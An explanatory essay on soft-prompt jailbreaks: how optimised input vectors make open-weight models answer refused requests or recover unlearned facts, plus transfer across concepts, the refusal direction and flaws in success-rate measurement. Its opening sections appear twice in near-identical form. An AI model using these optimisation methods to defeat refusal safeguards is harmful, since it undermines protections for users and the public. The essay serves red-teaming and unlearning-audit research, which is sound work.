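# Why one learned soft prompt can jailbreak many queries about the same concept

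## Soft prompts, refusals and the kinds of transfer

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors added to a language model's input to change the model's behaviour. Optimisation produces the vectors, which need not match any word, while the model's weights stay fixed. Engineers first used soft prompts to adapt a general model to a particular task, such as spotting duplicate questions. A soft prompt can also be a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse.

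A soft prompt optimised to jailbreak a model on a few queries about one subject can also work on other queries about that subject, with no further optimisation. The vectors may encode something about the subject. Or they may disable a refusal mechanism that the model uses for every subject, in which case the same vectors should work on queries about nearly any subject.

### Tokens, embeddings and soft prompts

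Before a language model processes a sentence, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a vector for each token, called an embedding, and passes these embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and a second step transforms each position separately (Akar, 2026, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*). Both steps add their output to a running vector at each position, whose values are the model's activations. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last of these activations.

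The vocabulary occupies a finite set of points in the embedding space. The other vectors in that space belong to no word, but the model can process them just as well. Akar calls such a vector a soft token.

*The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021) adds a trainable soft prompt to the query's embeddings. A query of *n* tokens becomes a matrix with *n* rows, one embedding per row. The soft prompt is a second matrix with *p* rows of free numbers. The model receives the two matrices stacked together and processes all *p* + *n* rows as if they were text. Training compares the model's output with the wanted output, works out how each number in the soft prompt contributed to the error, and adjusts only those numbers. For a model with 11 billion parameters, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 numbers. *Guiding Frozen Language Models with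 Learned Soft Prompts* (Lester and Constant, 2022) compares the soft prompt's role to that of a written instruction, except that the soft prompt doesn't have to consist of words.

We mostly can't tell what a soft prompt is about by reading it. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to their learned vectors and, apart from labels they had put in at the start, found nothing they could interpret. So we need experiments to find out whether a soft prompt is tied to a concept.

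Soft prompts give an optimiser more freedom than text does, but less than editing the activations directly. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) compared ten free input vectors with a method that also sets the activations at every layer. When the task was to turn restaurant data into sentences, the input vectors scored 62.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references, and the every-layer method scored 69.7. A soft prompt acts only through the frozen weights, so it can only bring out what the model could already compute.

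### Refusal training and unlearning

A chat model starts as a general text predictor. Developers then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights further so that it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. This training works well on plain requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave open chat models 100 harmful requests, and the models refused nearly all of them. But the training seems to leave the underlying knowledge in place, because the models gave harmful answers once the same researchers had edited the weights to switch off refusal, without showing the models any such answers.

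In unlearning, a developer tries to remove the knowledge itself, changing a trained model so that it no longer shows a chosen body of facts. Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) studied two cases in *Soft Prompt Threats*. One was a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The other was TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. Experimenters first teach a model these facts, then make it unlearn a small share of them.

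A refusing model declines to answer, while an unlearned model like the Harry Potter one usually gives a wrong answer. If a soft prompt gets the right answer from the unlearned model, suppressing refusal is unlikely to be the full explanation.

### What the optimiser minimises

Schwinn and colleagues set out two objectives. Let $E_i$ be the embedded query, $P$ the soft prompt, $f$ the frozen model, and $y_i$ a target, usually the opening words of an answer that complies. The sign $\|$ means "followed by". For a per-query soft prompt the optimiser solves

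$$\min_{P}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(E_i \,\|\, P),\; y_i\big).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the target words a low probability and zero when it gives them a probability of 1. Minimising it means finding the vectors that make a compliant opening as likely as possible after this one query.

For a universal soft prompt the optimiser looks for a single $P$ that does well on average over $N$ queries:

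$$\min_{P}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f(E_i \,\|\, P),\; y_i\big).$$

Neither formula has a term for the content of the answer. In the Harry Potter case, Schwinn and colleagues checked that their targets did not reveal the answers. The optimiser makes the model more likely to start answering, and the model then generates the rest of the answer.

Neither formula has a term for the concept. The concept enters only through the choice of the $N$ queries, and queries about one concept have other things in common. Questions about Harry Potter are all about the novels, but they are also all phrased as questions, and this model was trained not to answer them properly. Vectors that exploit any of these shared features will lower the average loss. A low loss on a single-concept training set therefore doesn't show whether the soft prompt is specific to the concept.

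Averaging over examples to get one reusable input is older than language-model jailbreaks. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found single, barely visible patterns that changed an image classifier's label for 78 to 94 percent of images outside the set used to compute them, depending on the network. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than the 1,000 classes, still fooled one network on more than 30 percent of new images. Any wrong label counted, which is an easier goal than getting a particular kind of answer. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to ordinary tokens, building a text suffix that can be attached to a wide range of harmful queries. Soft prompt jailbreaks combine this search for one reusable input with the learned vectors of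 prompt tuning, which dates from 2021.

### Three scopes of success

Suppose a researcher optimises a soft prompt on ten questions about one fictional world. It might work only on one of those questions. It might work on new questions about the same world, but not on questions about a different world or requests for malware. Or it might work on all of these.

The three scopes are one query, one concept and all concepts. They differ in how the soft prompt affects the attack success rate, which is the share of tested queries on which the attack works according to a stated judge. A soft prompt that works for only one query does not raise the rate on held-out queries (queries that the optimiser never used), even those about the same concept. One that works for a single concept raises the rate on held-out queries about that concept, but the rate for other concepts stays near its starting level.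 One that works for all concepts raises the rate on held-out queries about any concept.

"Concept-specific but prompt-general" is a fair description of the one-concept scope, where "prompt" means the user's query and not the soft prompt. "Prompt-general" means that the soft prompt succeeds on held-out queries about the same concept (within-concept transfer). "Concept-specific" means that transfer to other concepts (cross-concept transfer) fails, or is at least much weaker. An experiment on a single concept can support the first claim but can't test the second. Whether a soft prompt is concept-specific also depends on how broadly "concept" is defined. One that works for all wizard novels and no other books is specific if the concept is wizard novels, but general if each novel is a separate concept.

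The usual vocabulary has no term for a jailbreak that works only on queries about one concept. Arditi and colleagues divide jailbreaks into "general" and "prompt-specific" ones, and Schwinn and colleagues speak of universal and individual attacks. Both pairs describe how someone applied or optimised the attack, but this doesn't predict which queries it will work on. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) optimised text suffixes for one query at a time and found that some failed on their own query but succeeded on others. Likewise, a "universal" soft prompt optimised on many queries might work on only one concept.

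Cross-model transfer, which is separate from all three, means that an attack optimised on one model also works on another. An attack can work on many queries but few models, or the reverse. The image researchers had already measured the two separately. A pattern computed for one network, VGG-19, fooled that network on 78 percent of images and five others on 54 to 74 percent. Soft prompts face an extra obstacle because their vectors are coordinates in one model's embedding space, and another model may not use the same coordinates for anything similar. Attempts to transfer soft prompts between models have mostly failed.

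### Before the query or after it

People usually ask about a learned prefix, which is a set of vectors placed before the query, but much of the evidence comes from suffixes, which are vectors or text placed after it. In the chat models at issue, each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. A prefix can therefore change how the model represents the query itself, while a suffix leaves the activations at the query's positions unchanged. A suffix can only have an effect at its own positions, at the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, or in the answer.

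Placement matters somewhat for harmless tasks. When Li and Liang moved their learned activations from before the input to between input and output, the BLEU score on restaurant descriptions fell from 69.7 to 67.9 at best, which they attributed to the activations no longer influencing the input. *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports a much larger drop with a GPT-3 model and offers a different reason, that a suffix's position changes with the length of the input. For text jailbreaks, though, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan (2026) found in *Beyond Suffixes* that neither placement was consistently stronger across models.

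Similar success rates would not show that prefixes and suffixes work in the same way. A prefix could make a model represent a harmful query as innocuous from the start, which a suffix cannot do. Schwinn and colleagues placed their vectors after the query, so their finding that universal soft prompts succeed on held-out queries applies, strictly speaking, only to suffixes.

### The access an attacker needs

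An ordinary chat service accepts only text, which it converts into tokens from the vocabulary, so a user can't enter a vector that matches no token. To use a soft prompt, an attacker must feed vectors straight into the model. To optimise one by the method above, the attacker must also compute how the loss changes with each number in the prompt. In practice, this requires a model with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

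This limits how much soft prompts add to the dangers of an open model. Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model or, as Arditi and colleagues did, by editing the weights directly. Schwinn and colleagues argue that soft prompts take less compute than fine-tuning, and also recommend them for finding out what information a supposedly unlearned model still contains. This second use seems to me the stronger reason to study them.

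### The refusal direction

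## Soft prompts, refusals and the kinds of transfer

A soft prompt is a short sequence of numerical vectors added to a language model's input to change its behaviour. Optimisation produces the vectors, which need not match any word, while the model's weights stay fixed. Engineers first used soft prompts to adapt a general model to a particular task, such as spotting duplicate questions. A soft prompt can also work as a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to answer requests its developers trained it to refuse.

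A soft prompt optimised on a few queries about one subject can jailbreak other queries about that subject with no further optimisation. The vectors may encode something about the subject. Or they may disable a refusal mechanism that applies to all subjects, in which case they should work on queries about nearly any subject.

### Tokens, embeddings and soft prompts

Software splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, before a language model processes it. The model has a vector for each token, called its embedding, and passes these embeddings through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between token positions, and a second step transforms each position separately (Akar, *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, 2026). Both steps add their output to a running vector at each position, whose values are the model's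 activations. The model uses the final activations to compute probabilities for the next token.

The vocabulary occupies a finite set of points in the embedding space. The model can also compute with the other vectors in that space, which correspond to no word. Akar calls such a vector a soft token.

Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, add a learned soft prompt to the query's embeddings. A query of *n* tokens becomes a matrix with *n* rows, one embedding per row. The soft prompt is a second matrix with *p* rows of trainable numbers. They stack the two matrices, and the model processes all *p* + *n* rows as if they were text. Training compares the model's output with the wanted output, calculates how each number in the soft prompt contributed to the error, and adjusts only those numbers. For a model with 11 billion parameters,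 a soft prompt of five vectors contains 20,480 numbers. Lester and Constant (2022), in *Guiding Frozen Language Models with Learned Soft Prompts*, compare the soft prompt's role to that of a written instruction, except that a soft prompt need not consist of words.

We mostly can't tell what a soft prompt is about by inspecting its vectors. Lester and colleagues looked up the vocabulary words nearest to their learned vectors and found nothing they could interpret, apart from labels they had put in at the start. So we need experiments to find out whether a soft prompt is tied to a concept.

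Soft prompts give an optimiser more freedom than text does, but less than editing the activations directly. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) compared ten learned input vectors with a method that also sets the activations at every layer. On a task of turning restaurant data into sentences, the input vectors scored 62.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human-written references, while the fuller method scored 69.7. A soft prompt acts only through the frozen weights, so it can only bring out what the model could already compute.

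### Refusal training and unlearning

A chat model starts as a general text predictor. Developers then fine-tune it, adjusting its weights further so that it follows instructions but refuses harmful ones. This training works well on plain requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) gave open chat models 100 harmful requests, and the models refused nearly all of them. But the training seems to leave the underlying knowledge in place. When the same researchers switched off refusal by editing the weights, the models gave harmful answers, even though the edit used no examples of such answers.

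Unlearning is meant to remove a chosen body of facts from a trained model, so that its outputs no longer show them. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2024) examines two cases. One is a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had fine-tuned to forget Harry Potter. The other is TOFU, a benchmark in which experimenters teach a model invented facts and then make it unlearn a small share of them.

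A model trained to forget a subject, such as Harry Potter, usually answers questions about it incorrectly instead of refusing. If a soft prompt gets the right answer out of such a model, suppressing refusal is unlikely to be the full explanation.

### What the optimiser minimises

Schwinn and colleagues set out two objectives. Let $E_i$ be the embedded query, $P$ the soft prompt, $f$ the frozen model, and $y_i$ a target, usually the opening words of an answer that complies. The sign $\|$ means "followed by". For a per-query soft prompt the optimiser solves

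$$\min_{P}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f(E_i \,\|\, P),\; y_i\big).$$

The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}$ is large when the model gives the target words a low probability and zero when it gives them a probability of one. Minimising it means finding the vectors that make a compliant opening as likely as possible after this one query.

For a universal soft prompt the optimiser looks for a single $P$ that does well on average over $N$ queries:

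$$\min_{P}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(f(E_i \,\|\, P),\; y_i\big).$$

Neither formula needs the content of the answer. In the Harry Potter case, Schwinn and colleagues chose targets that did not reveal the answers. The optimiser pushes the model to start answering, and the model supplies the rest.

Neither formula has a term for the concept, which enters only through the choice of the $N$ queries. Queries about one concept have other things in common. Questions about Harry Potter are all about the novels, but they are also all phrased as questions, and the model was trained not to answer any of them properly. Vectors that exploit any of these shared features will lower the average loss, so a low loss on a single-concept training set doesn't show whether the soft prompt is bound to the concept.

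The idea of averaging over examples to get one reusable input is older than language-model jailbreaks. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found single, barely visible patterns that changed an image classifier's label for 78 to 94 percent of new images, depending on the network. A pattern learned from only 500 images, fewer than the 1,000 classes, still fooled one network on more than 30 percent of new images. Any wrong label counted as a success, which is an easier goal than getting a particular kind of answer. Prompt tuning contributed the learned vectors in 2021. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, built a version from ordinary tokens, a text suffix that can be attached to a wide range of harmful queries. Soft prompt jailbreaks combine the learned vectors of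 prompt tuning with the search for one input that works across many examples.

### Three scopes of success

Suppose a researcher optimises a soft prompt on one question, or ten, about a single fictional world. The prompt might work only on those questions. It might also work on new questions about the same world, but not on questions about a different world or on requests for malware. Or it might work on all of these.

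A soft prompt can work for one query, one concept or all concepts. These scopes differ in the attack success rate on held-out queries, which is the share of queries not used by the optimiser on which the attack works according to a stated judge. A soft prompt that works for one query gives a rate no higher than without it, even on other queries about the same concept. One that works for one concept raises the rate for that concept but leaves it near its starting level for others. One that works for all concepts raises the rate for all of them.

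"Concept-specific but prompt-general" is a fair description of the one-concept scope, where "prompt" means the user's query and not the soft prompt. "Prompt-general" requires within-concept transfer, which is success on held-out queries about the same concept. "Concept-specific" requires cross-concept transfer, which is success on queries about a different concept, to fail or at least be much weaker. An experiment on a single concept can show that a soft prompt is prompt-general, but not whether it is concept-specific. The answer also depends on how broadly "concept" is defined. A soft prompt that works for all wizard novels and no other books is concept-specific if wizard novels count as one concept, but not if each novel is its own concept.

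The usual terms don't cover a jailbreak that works only on queries about one concept. Arditi and colleagues divide jailbreaks into "general" and "prompt-specific" ones, and Schwinn and colleagues speak of universal and individual attacks. Both pairs describe how someone applied or optimised the attack, which is a poor guide to where it will work. In *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025) optimised text suffixes for one query at a time and found that some failed on their own query but worked on others. Likewise, a "universal" soft prompt optimised on many queries might work on only one concept.

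Cross-model transfer, where an attack optimised on one model works on another, is separate from all three. An attack can work for many queries but on few models, or the reverse. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues distinguished transfer across images from transfer across networks. A pattern they computed for one network, VGG-19, fooled that network on 78 percent of images and five other networks on 54 to 74 percent. Soft prompts face an extra obstacle because their vectors are coordinates in one model's embedding space, and another model need not use the same coordinates for anything similar. Attempts to transfer soft prompts between models have mostly failed.

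### Before the query or after it

People usually ask about a learned prefix, which is a set of vectors placed before the query, but much of the evidence comes from vectors or text placed after it. In the chat models discussed here, each position can draw on earlier positions but not later ones. A prefix can therefore change how the model represents the query itself. A suffix leaves the activations at the query's positions unchanged, so it can have an effect only at its own positions, at the formatting tokens that mark the end of the user's turn, or in the answer.

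The prompt's placement matters somewhat for harmless tasks. When Li and Liang moved their learned activations from before the input to between input and output, the BLEU score on restaurant descriptions fell from 69.7 to at best 67.9, which they attributed to the activations no longer influencing how the model processed the input. *Black-box Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Language Models* (2022) reports a large drop with a GPT-3 model, but attributes it to the suffix's position changing with the length of the input. For text jailbreaks, however, *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) found that neither placement was consistently stronger across models.

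Prefixes and suffixes might work differently even if their success rates were similar. A prefix could make a model represent a harmful query as innocuous from the start, which a suffix cannot do. Schwinn and colleagues placed their vectors after the query, so their finding that universal soft prompts succeed on held-out queries applies, strictly speaking, only to suffixes.

### The access an attacker needs

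An ordinary chat service accepts text and converts it into tokens from the vocabulary, so a user can't enter a vector that lies between words. To use a soft prompt, an attacker must be able to feed vectors directly into the model. Optimising one by the method above also requires the model's weights, because the attacker has to compute how the loss changes with each number in the prompt. In practice, that means using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

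This limits how much soft prompts add to the dangers of such a model. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away, or edit them out as Arditi and colleagues did. Schwinn and colleagues argue that soft prompts are more efficient than fine-tuning. But they also recommend using them to find out what a supposedly unlearned model still contains, which is probably the better reason to study them.

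### The refusal direction

If all concepts share one refusal mechanism, it ought to be visible in the activations, and Arditi and colleagues proposed a simple way to find it. They ran a chat model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at a given layer, at a given formatting token after the instruction. The refusal direction is the difference between the two averages:

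$$r = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{q \in H} a(q)\;-\;\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{q \in B} a(q),$$

where $H$ is the harmful set, $B$ the harmless set and $a(q)$ the activation for instruction $q$. Each layer and token position gives its own candidate for $r$. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate validation set while otherwise changing the model's behaviour least.

Removing the component along $r$ from every activation made models comply with harmful requests, and adding $r$ made them refuse harmless ones. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model refused on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous. The pattern held in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

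The harmful instructions came from four collections covering many kinds of harm, so features specific to one subject should largely average out. That makes $r$ a natural candidate for the shared mechanism, though particular subjects may also have mechanisms of their own. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal, with the safety-related ones closer to one another than to those for, say, a missing capability. Yet steering a model along any of these directions had much the same effect, so separate directions do not necessarily imply separate mechanisms. The proposed explanation is that all the categories share a core of features, and each also has some of its own that shape the style of the refusal.

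A second complication is what $r$ measures. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that in later work Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. A jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful while answering it. The method for finding $r$ sorts instructions by harmfulness and then selects a vector for its control over refusal, so $r$ may well combine the two.

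## How transfer across queries is measured

To measure transfer, a researcher optimises a soft prompt on some queries and tests it on others. How strongly a success supports transfer depends on how different the two sets are.

### Choosing the held-out queries

Suppose a model has unlearned the Harry Potter novels, and a soft prompt is learned from ten questions about them, including who teaches Potions at Hogwarts. The easiest test of transfer is a paraphrase of that question. Success shows that the prompt doesn't depend on the exact wording, but a soft prompt that had only stored the name Snape would also pass.

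If the soft prompt also recovers a different fact, such as the name of Hermione's cat, that is within-concept transfer. The prompt might still cover only part of the concept. A researcher can check this by holding out a whole sub-topic, for instance by optimising on questions about characters and testing on questions about the rules of Quidditch.

The hardest test of transfer uses queries about a different concept. Success on these queries suggests that the concepts share a mechanism. Failure suggests that the soft prompt is specific to its own concept, but only if it worked well on that concept. The model must also withhold more than one subject. A model that has unlearned only Harry Potter still answers questions about Middle-earth, so a soft prompt has nothing to recover. Models trained to refuse are easier to use for this test because they refuse requests on many subjects.

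Researchers often just split a benchmark into two parts. Schwinn and colleagues optimised on a quarter or a half of a collection of harmful requests and tested on the rest. The quarter was 130 requests, which matches a quarter of AdvBench, the collection of 520 that Zou and colleagues released with their text suffixes. AdvBench contains many near-copies. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) compared every pair of AdvBench requests and found that over 45 percent were near-identical to another at a similarity threshold of 0.95, and over 11 percent were almost exact copies at 0.99. At 0.85, only about 11 percent of AdvBench was unique, compared with nearly 94 percent of an equally large sample of GSM8K, a collection of maths problems. HarmBench, another common set of harmful requests, had fewer duplicates, with 16 percent at the same threshold.

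Near-copies turn a test on new queries into a test on paraphrases. If a held-out request has $m$ near-copies, and a random fraction $f$ of the benchmark goes into optimisation, the chance that the optimiser used at least one of the copies is about

$$1-(1-f)^m.$$

The chance that at least one of three copies lands in the optimisation set is 88 percent for an even split and 58 percent when only a quarter of the requests go into optimisation. Near-copies usually share a subject, so they inflate measured transfer within a concept but not across concepts, which makes a soft prompt look more concept-specific than it is. Putting each group of near-copies entirely on one side of the split, or keeping one request per group, avoids this. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) used a subset of 50 AdvBench requests from which earlier researchers had removed the duplicates.

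### The transfer matrix

With several concepts, the natural way to lay out the results is a transfer matrix. Let $M_{ij}$ be the attack success rate on held-out queries about concept $j$ for a soft prompt optimised on concept $i$. The diagonal entries $M_{ii}$ measure within-concept transfer, and the others measure cross-concept transfer. Let $T_i$ be the success rate on the queries used in optimisation. For $K$ concepts, two differences summarise row $i$:

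$$G_i = T_i - M_{ii}, \qquad D_i = M_{ii} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq i} M_{ij}.$$

The within-concept gap, $G_i$, is how much success a soft prompt loses on new queries about the same concept. The cross-concept drop, $D_i$, is how much more it loses on queries about other concepts. A soft prompt that is prompt-general but concept-specific has high success on the queries it was trained on, a small gap and a large drop. If the drop is small too, the soft prompt works for all the concepts tested.

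The figures in this example are invented. They are success rates in percent on held-out requests.

| | Tested on fraud | Tested on malware |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised on fraud | 90 | 68 |
| Optimised on malware | 88 | 70 |
| No soft prompt | 4 | 2 |

The diagonal entries, 90 and 70, are both far above the rates without a soft prompt. The malware soft prompt also does almost as well on fraud as the fraud soft prompt does, so testing each soft prompt only on its own concept could make them look more specific to their concepts than they are.

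A single row can also mislead, because some concepts have easier requests than others. In this example, fraud requests are easier than malware requests. The fraud soft prompt loses 22 points when tested on malware, which alone would suggest partial specificity, but the malware soft prompt gains 18 points when tested on fraud, so the average drop is only 2 points. Averaging over all rows removes differences in difficulty because every concept has equal weight on and off the diagonal. With 50 test requests per cell, a rate of 70 percent has a standard error of about 6.5 points, so a 2-point drop can't be distinguished from zero.

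*JailbreakBench* (2024) provides 100 harmful requests that can be used to build such a matrix. They fall into ten categories of ten, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). If half of each category is used for optimisation, each cell is based on only five requests, so its value can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. The benchmark is more useful for its pairing of each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic. The harmless request shouldn't trigger a refusal, so comparing a soft prompt's effect on the two can help separate the topic from the refusal.

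Researchers have measured cross-topic transfer matrices for text suffixes and fine-tuned models. A drop in transfer between topics could also come from differences in phrasing. If all the fraud requests ask for an email and all the malware requests ask for code, a soft prompt tied to emails will appear tied to fraud.

### Who decides what counts as success

The simplest way to judge an answer is to check it for refusal phrases such as "Sorry" or "I can't assist", and count it as a success if it contains none. Schwinn and colleagues used this method and pointed out that it counts a harmful answer that includes an apology as a refusal, and nonsense as a success. They added a toxicity classifier, a small model that scores text for abusive content, but found that it often missed subtle cases. This is a serious gap for jailbreaks, since good instructions for fraud need not contain abusive language.

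A language model can also act as the judge, reading both the request and the answer. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight kinds of jailbreak on three open models and scored the answers with a phrase list, a classifier trained on human preferences, and a language model that rated how specific and convincing each answer was. One jailbreak translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. Its success rate was 96.0 percent by the phrase list, 62.7 percent by the classifier and 2.7 percent by the language model. On one of the open models, 31 of 50 answers only translated the request back into English. But the classifier was stricter than the language model on a jailbreak that wraps requests in a science-fiction story, passing none of the answers while the language model passed 37.3 percent.

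Language-model judges also make mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected 6,642 answers that one judge had marked as harmful, from five attacks on four open models. Human labellers agreed in only 1,437 cases, about 22 percent (calculated from the counts, because the paper swaps the percentages for agreement and disagreement). Other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But these answers were harder to judge than usual, because the selection had already removed plain refusals.

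Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a formula for how such errors distort a success rate. Applied to the transfer matrix, let $t_j$ be the share of real successes on concept $j$ that the judge recognises, and $u_j$ the share of failures that it wrongly passes. The expected measured rate is

$$\hat M_{ij} = t_j M_{ij} + u_j\,(1-M_{ij}).$$

Two systems can therefore look different when they are equally vulnerable. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, the true rate is 50 percent for both and the judge is 80 percent accurate on both, yet the measured rates come out at 60 and 46 percent. The same could happen between two concepts, since subtle propaganda is probably harder to judge than explicit violence. Comparing two soft prompts on the *same* concept is safer:

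$$\hat M_{jj}-\hat M_{ij} = (t_j-u_j)(M_{jj}-M_{ij}).$$

For any judge better than chance, the errors shrink a real difference but don't create one.

This holds only if the error rates are the same for both soft prompts. A soft prompt used outside its own concept might stop the model from refusing but make it produce nonsense, which would count as a success under the phrase list. The matrix would then show similar success rates across concepts, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the soft prompt works for every concept.

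With unlearned facts, a judge can check whether the answer is correct. Schwinn and colleagues used 55 Harry Potter questions with short answers and searched each response for the right one. For TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts, they measured how many words a response shared with the reference answer, which gives some credit to a wrong answer with similar wording. Correctness is the most informative of these criteria because it excludes fluent nonsense, though not lucky guesses. Harmful requests rarely have a reference answer. Even the human labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an answer as harmful if the model was trying to comply, whether or not the instructions would work. Unlike success rates for unlearned facts, which measure knowledge, jailbreak success rates therefore mostly measure willingness to answer.

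### One attempt or many

An optimiser goes through many versions of a soft prompt before it reaches the last one. Schwinn and colleagues report a last-step success rate, which uses only the final version, and a cumulative success rate, which counts a query if any of several responses succeeds. If $R_i$ is the set of responses to query $i$ and $a_i$ the correct answer, the cumulative rate is

$$\mathrm{CU} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[a_i\in R_i].$$

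Schwinn and colleagues argue that deleted information shouldn't come out even after many attempts. That is a reasonable standard for security, but the cumulative success rate, which counts a query if any version of the soft prompt succeeds on it, is a poor measure of whether *one* soft prompt works for many queries. If an early version succeeds only on one query and a late version only on another, the cumulative rate for the two is 100 percent, although no single soft prompt worked for both. The choice of rate matters because Schwinn and colleagues found that the final versions did worse than earlier ones.

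Extra attempts also raise the rate without any improvement in the attack. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a 1 percent chance of success per attempt, which grows to about 60 percent over 90 attempts. The judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. A judge that wrongly marks 1 percent of harmless answers as successes, independently each time, would mark at least one success for 63 percent of queries after 100 attempts, even if the model never gave a harmful answer.

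A cumulative success rate needs a baseline in which the model gets the same queries equally many times without the attack. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 their 50 requests unchanged. With one answer per request, the success rate was zero according to all three judges. With 100 answers per request, it rose to 100 percent by the phrase list, 80 percent by the classifier and 50 percent by the language model. An informal check by hand gave about 42 percent.

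Chouldechova and colleagues found much the same with 160 requests from an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks. They sent Llama 2 each request 50 times, with sampling set to be unusually random, and succeeded on 83 percent of the requests. The best jailbreak in the earlier comparison had reached 88 percent, by a different judge. Many of the requests were harmless (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), so the 83 percent exaggerates the danger. But the jailbreaks were tested on the same requests, so the result still casts doubt on how much they add to repeated sampling.

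Soft prompt attacks also need to be compared with a baseline of ordinary sampling. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 ordinary responses to each Harry Potter question, the unlearned model got 27.8 percent of the questions right at least once. Their best soft prompt attack reached 30.9 percent, or about two more questions.

### When the soft prompt supplies the answer

Even when the first attempt gives a correct answer, the information can come from the soft prompt rather than the model, as Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*.

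They wanted to know whether soft prompts could serve as an audit of unlearning. If unlearning works, getting a fact out of the model should take more soft tokens than before. For each question they optimised a separate soft prompt with the full answer as the target, and doubled the number of soft tokens, up to 16, whenever the optimisation failed. They compared models that had never trained on TOFU, models fine-tuned on it, and models that had then unlearned part of it by one of seven methods. These are the average numbers of soft tokens needed:

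| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Fine-tuned on TOFU | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Fine-tuned, then unlearned | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

None of the differences was statistically significant. The spread was about as large as the averages, so the tests could have missed a small difference, but there is no sign of a large one. The Llama 2 column is cleaner evidence because Llama 2 came out before TOFU, whereas Chen and colleagues note that newer models might have been trained on it. On Harry Potter, the unlearned model needed four to seven soft tokens on average, depending on how the prompt was formatted, compared with 5.6 for Llama 3, which had not unlearned the novels.

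To rule out prior knowledge altogether, Chen and colleagues then used random strings of characters as targets. They left out the query, so the model's only input was the soft prompt. One soft token could produce 150 random characters, and ten could produce over 400. Some runs failed and had to be restarted, but the model eventually produced all five strings tested at each length.

The strings used 94 different characters, so each character carries about 6.6 bits, and 150 of them carry just under 1,000. A single soft token in these models has 4,096 adjustable numbers, so storing the string takes about a quarter of a bit per number, and the frozen model only has to decode it.

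A soft prompt optimised on the answer to a single query cannot show that the model knew the answer, because whoever writes the target must already have the answer, and the optimiser can write it into the vectors. This objection is weaker against the Harry Potter experiments by Schwinn and colleagues, whose targets did not contain the answers.

Held-out queries remove most of the remaining doubt about whether an answer comes from the model or from the soft prompt. Suppose a soft prompt optimised on ten Harry Potter facts, including who teaches Potions, also elicits the name of Hermione's cat. That name appeared in none of the targets, so optimisation gave no incentive to store it in the prompt, and the model most likely supplied it. Chen and colleagues optimised a separate soft prompt for every question, so their experiments don't test transfer to held-out queries.

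Even on new questions, a soft prompt can score well without unlocking any knowledge. Questions about one fictional world draw on a small pool of names, and "Snape" may be the right answer to several of them. A soft prompt that makes the main characters' names more likely would score well on such questions, so the held-out *answers* have to be new as well. One fact about a concept can also give clues to others. If the targets contain full answers about an invented novelist, they may mention her home town or the titles of her books, and a capable model could work out other answers from these details.

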